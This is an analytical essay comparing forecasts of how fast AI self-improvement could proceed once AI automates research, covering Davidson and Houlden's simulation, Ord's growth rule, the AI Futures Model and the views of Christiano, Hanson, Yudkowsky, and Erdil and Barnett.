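The agency completes 26 doublings in the first year, equivalent to six and a half years of software progress, or about 3.2 years of overall progress. Almost all the speed comes from the eightfold gain at the start, and self-sustaining acceleration adds very little. Research is fastest after eight doublings, when it is only 16 per cent faster than on the first day and r has already fallen below 1.

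The published probabilities, however, cannot have come from the published conversion of years into doublings. That conversion counts each year before the ceiling as four doublings, but the other published assumptions make a year of overall progress eight doublings. At four doublings per year, even the highest ceiling would allow only 64, or eight years of overall progress, so ten years of progress in one year would be impossible. At eight, the central run has room for 88 doublings instead of 44 and completes 35 in the first year, or about 4.4 years' worth. The conclusion that a year would bring several years of progress holds under either conversion.

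### Which inputs matter

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the 44 doublings of room, except where the ceiling changes. It shows how many years of overall progress happen in the first year, compared with 3.2 in the central run.

| Input | With the low value | With the high value |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up (2 or 32) | 1.0 | 4.1 |
| Effective r (0.4 or 3.6) | 0.9 | 5.5, where it reaches the ceiling |
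| Room (6 or 16 years) | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Effective parallel returns (0.15 or 0.6) | 3.4 | 2.9 |

With r at 3.6, the agency reaches the ceiling after about three and a half months. The height of the ceiling matters less in the first year, but it limits how extreme a run can be. In response to commenters, Davidson raised the upper bound on improvement beyond the brain from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude. This hardly changed the chance of three years' progress in one year, but it raised the chance of ten years' progress by about ten percentage points. The chance of 15 years' progress within four months rose from almost zero to about 10 per cent.

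The rule for how r declines may matter even more than the height of the ceiling. In Davidson and Houlden's model, the ceiling slows the agency from the first doubling, however far away it is. Ord suggests a different form:

dA/dt = f(A) − f(A)²/K

Here K is the ceiling on A. If f(A) equals A, growth is 1 per cent slower when A is 1 per cent of K, and half as fast when A is half of K, so the ceiling would barely slow an agency far below it. If r stayed at 1.2 until the end of the central run, all 44 doublings would take 8.6 months. If r instead declines under the rule, the agency completes only 26 of them in a year. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their rule could be badly wrong in either direction, since returns might hold up for longer, or might collapse early if further gains needed huge experiments.

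Two variants of the simulation change the results less. Allowing for retraining leaves the probabilities almost the same. In the other variant, AI speeds up research gradually over five years before taking it over completely, and the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32 per cent. Davidson and Houlden attribute the increase to their higher values for r and the ceiling, which they chose because this version starts with more of the easy gains still available.

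The estimates are too low because they assume a fixed stock of chips. Davidson thinks growing computing power could let ten years of progress fit into six months instead of twelve. It would add perhaps only one extra year of progress to the total over the year, because software progress slows down quickly once r is below 1.

Like Tadepalli, one reader doubted that any number of weaker researchers can replace much better ones. Davidson agreed that most progress would probably come from better minds. His model treats each gain in ability as equivalent to adding a certain number of copies, and it sets no limit on how much further copies can help. He considers both steps unrealistic and hopes the errors roughly cancel. If they do not, a run driven by better minds could be much faster than the simulated one.

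### The AI Futures Project

The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives a similar range of outcomes but gets there differently. It puts most weight on research taste, the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Once AI writes all the code, a laboratory still has limited computing power for experiments, so it gains mainly by getting more from each experiment.

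The model estimates the time from an "automated coder" to superintelligence. An automated coder can replace a company's whole coding staff but not yet its best researchers. Superintelligence is defined as AI that exceeds the best humans at virtually every cognitive task by twice the gap between the best and the median professional. With Eli Lifland's inputs, the model gives a 26 per cent chance that this takes less than a year and a 43 per cent chance that it takes less than three. Lifland's own estimates are higher, at 30 and 60 per cent, because the model omits automated chip production and the option of moving to research that needs fewer experiments.

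The project also models a case in which only taste improves, with no gains in coding or computing power. With the median inputs, each doubling of the speed-up that AI gives to research would take 20 per cent longer than the last. If the first took a month, ten would take 26 months. In 38 per cent of simulations, the doublings get shorter. In 17 per cent, each takes at most about 0.7 times as long as the one before, as in the median case of the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, and ten would then take at most a little over three months. In the full model, superintelligence can still arrive quickly when these doublings lengthen, because computing power also grows.

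Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on the model with Lifland, thinks disputes about how to model takeoff currently matter more than evidence about particular inputs. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) shows that changing one of the model's 33 parameters can move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project published an update whose title places the intelligence explosion in 2027. These dates concern when a run would start, and an earlier run would not necessarily be shorter.

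### How the estimates compare

Some of the best-known estimates don't come from simulations. Davidson and Houlden quote Yudkowsky's view that the explosion would last "months or years, or days or seconds". They also cite Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that a software explosion would last more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress.

Paul Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds* argues for a slow takeoff. Christiano expects the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He reasons that somewhat weaker AI will exist before very powerful AI and will already have transformed the economy. Even this "slow" takeoff would be fast, because an economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19 per cent a year.

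| Source | Estimate | What it assumes | What drives it | Maximum or expected course? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Seconds to years | An agency that redesigns its own mind and uses every opening | Returns on cognitive reinvestment | Maximum |
| Hanson | A transition of a few years at most, then an economy that doubles every week to month | The next jump resembles earlier ones | Size of past jumps in growth | Expected course |
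| Christiano | A four-year doubling of output before a one-year doubling | People put weaker AI to use first | How gradually AI improves and spreads | Expected course |
| Davidson and Houlden | About 60% for 3 years of progress in one, 20% for 10 | AI does all the research, with fixed chips and no pauses | Initial speed-up, r and the ceiling | Close to the maximum, for software alone |
| AI Futures Project | 30% for superintelligence within a year of the automated coder, 60% within three (Lifland) | Computing power keeps growing | How fast research taste improves | Expected course |
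| Ord | Four phases, with no dates | Rounds of improvement have a shortest possible length | The floor on generation time | Form of the fastest growth |
| Erdil and Barnett | Software stalls within about a tenfold gain | Improvement soon runs out without other inputs | Room for software to improve alone | Both |

The rows measure different things. Hanson and Christiano describe the world economy, Davidson and Houlden describe software, and the AI Futures Project counts the time between two levels of ability. A laboratory could make ten years of software progress in one year while the economy took four years to double, so Christiano and Davidson could both be right.

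### Disagreements about the maximum

Yudkowsky's shortest times conflict with Davidson and Houlden's. To complete 44 doublings in a day at a constant pace, an agency would have to do software research about 4,000 times as fast as people recently have. Davidson and Houlden's upper bound for the initial speed-up is 32-fold. They mention a 417-fold forecast from the work behind *AI 2027*, but it is for AI as good as the best human researchers, a higher standard than theirs. A run lasting days would therefore require either much better minds than their model starts with or acceleration well beyond their central case. One lasting seconds would also require improvements that take almost no time to train or test.

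Erdil and Barnett's doubt also concerns the maximum, because an agency whose software had stopped improving could not get further by coordinating better or working faster. They dispute how far the run goes more than how fast it starts. A tenfold gain is only 3.3 doublings, which the central run completes in about five weeks, so an agency could stall where they expect and still have improved faster than any human laboratory.

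Ord disagrees with forecasts of singular growth but not with forecasts of very fast progress. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no acceleration afterwards, each year would bring a decade of human progress. He calls this potentially dangerous even though the shape of the progress curve would not change.

### Disagreements about delay

Christiano's case for slow growth depends partly on how firms adopt AI before it can run everything. A rational agency need not wait for other firms to buy its products or reorganise their work, except where it needs their money or chips. Hanson's forecast, too, is for an economy of competing owners, and it gives the average pace across them.

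The AI Futures Project also starts measuring earlier than Davidson and Houlden, who begin with systems that can already replace every human researcher. Part of the time it measures passes while AI coders still lack the judgement of the best researchers. The time spent reaching full automation matters for forecasting real events, but we can learn little from it about how fast an agency could improve itself afterwards.

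Reviews, permits and pauses explain further gaps between forecasts, but most of these delays fall outside the question of how fast a rational agency could improve itself. A shortage of computing power for experiments still counts, because the agency would face it too. A sceptic who expects slow progress because 30 million AI researchers would have to share the same chips therefore disagrees with a believer in a fast maximum, while one who expects it because managers will hesitate need not.
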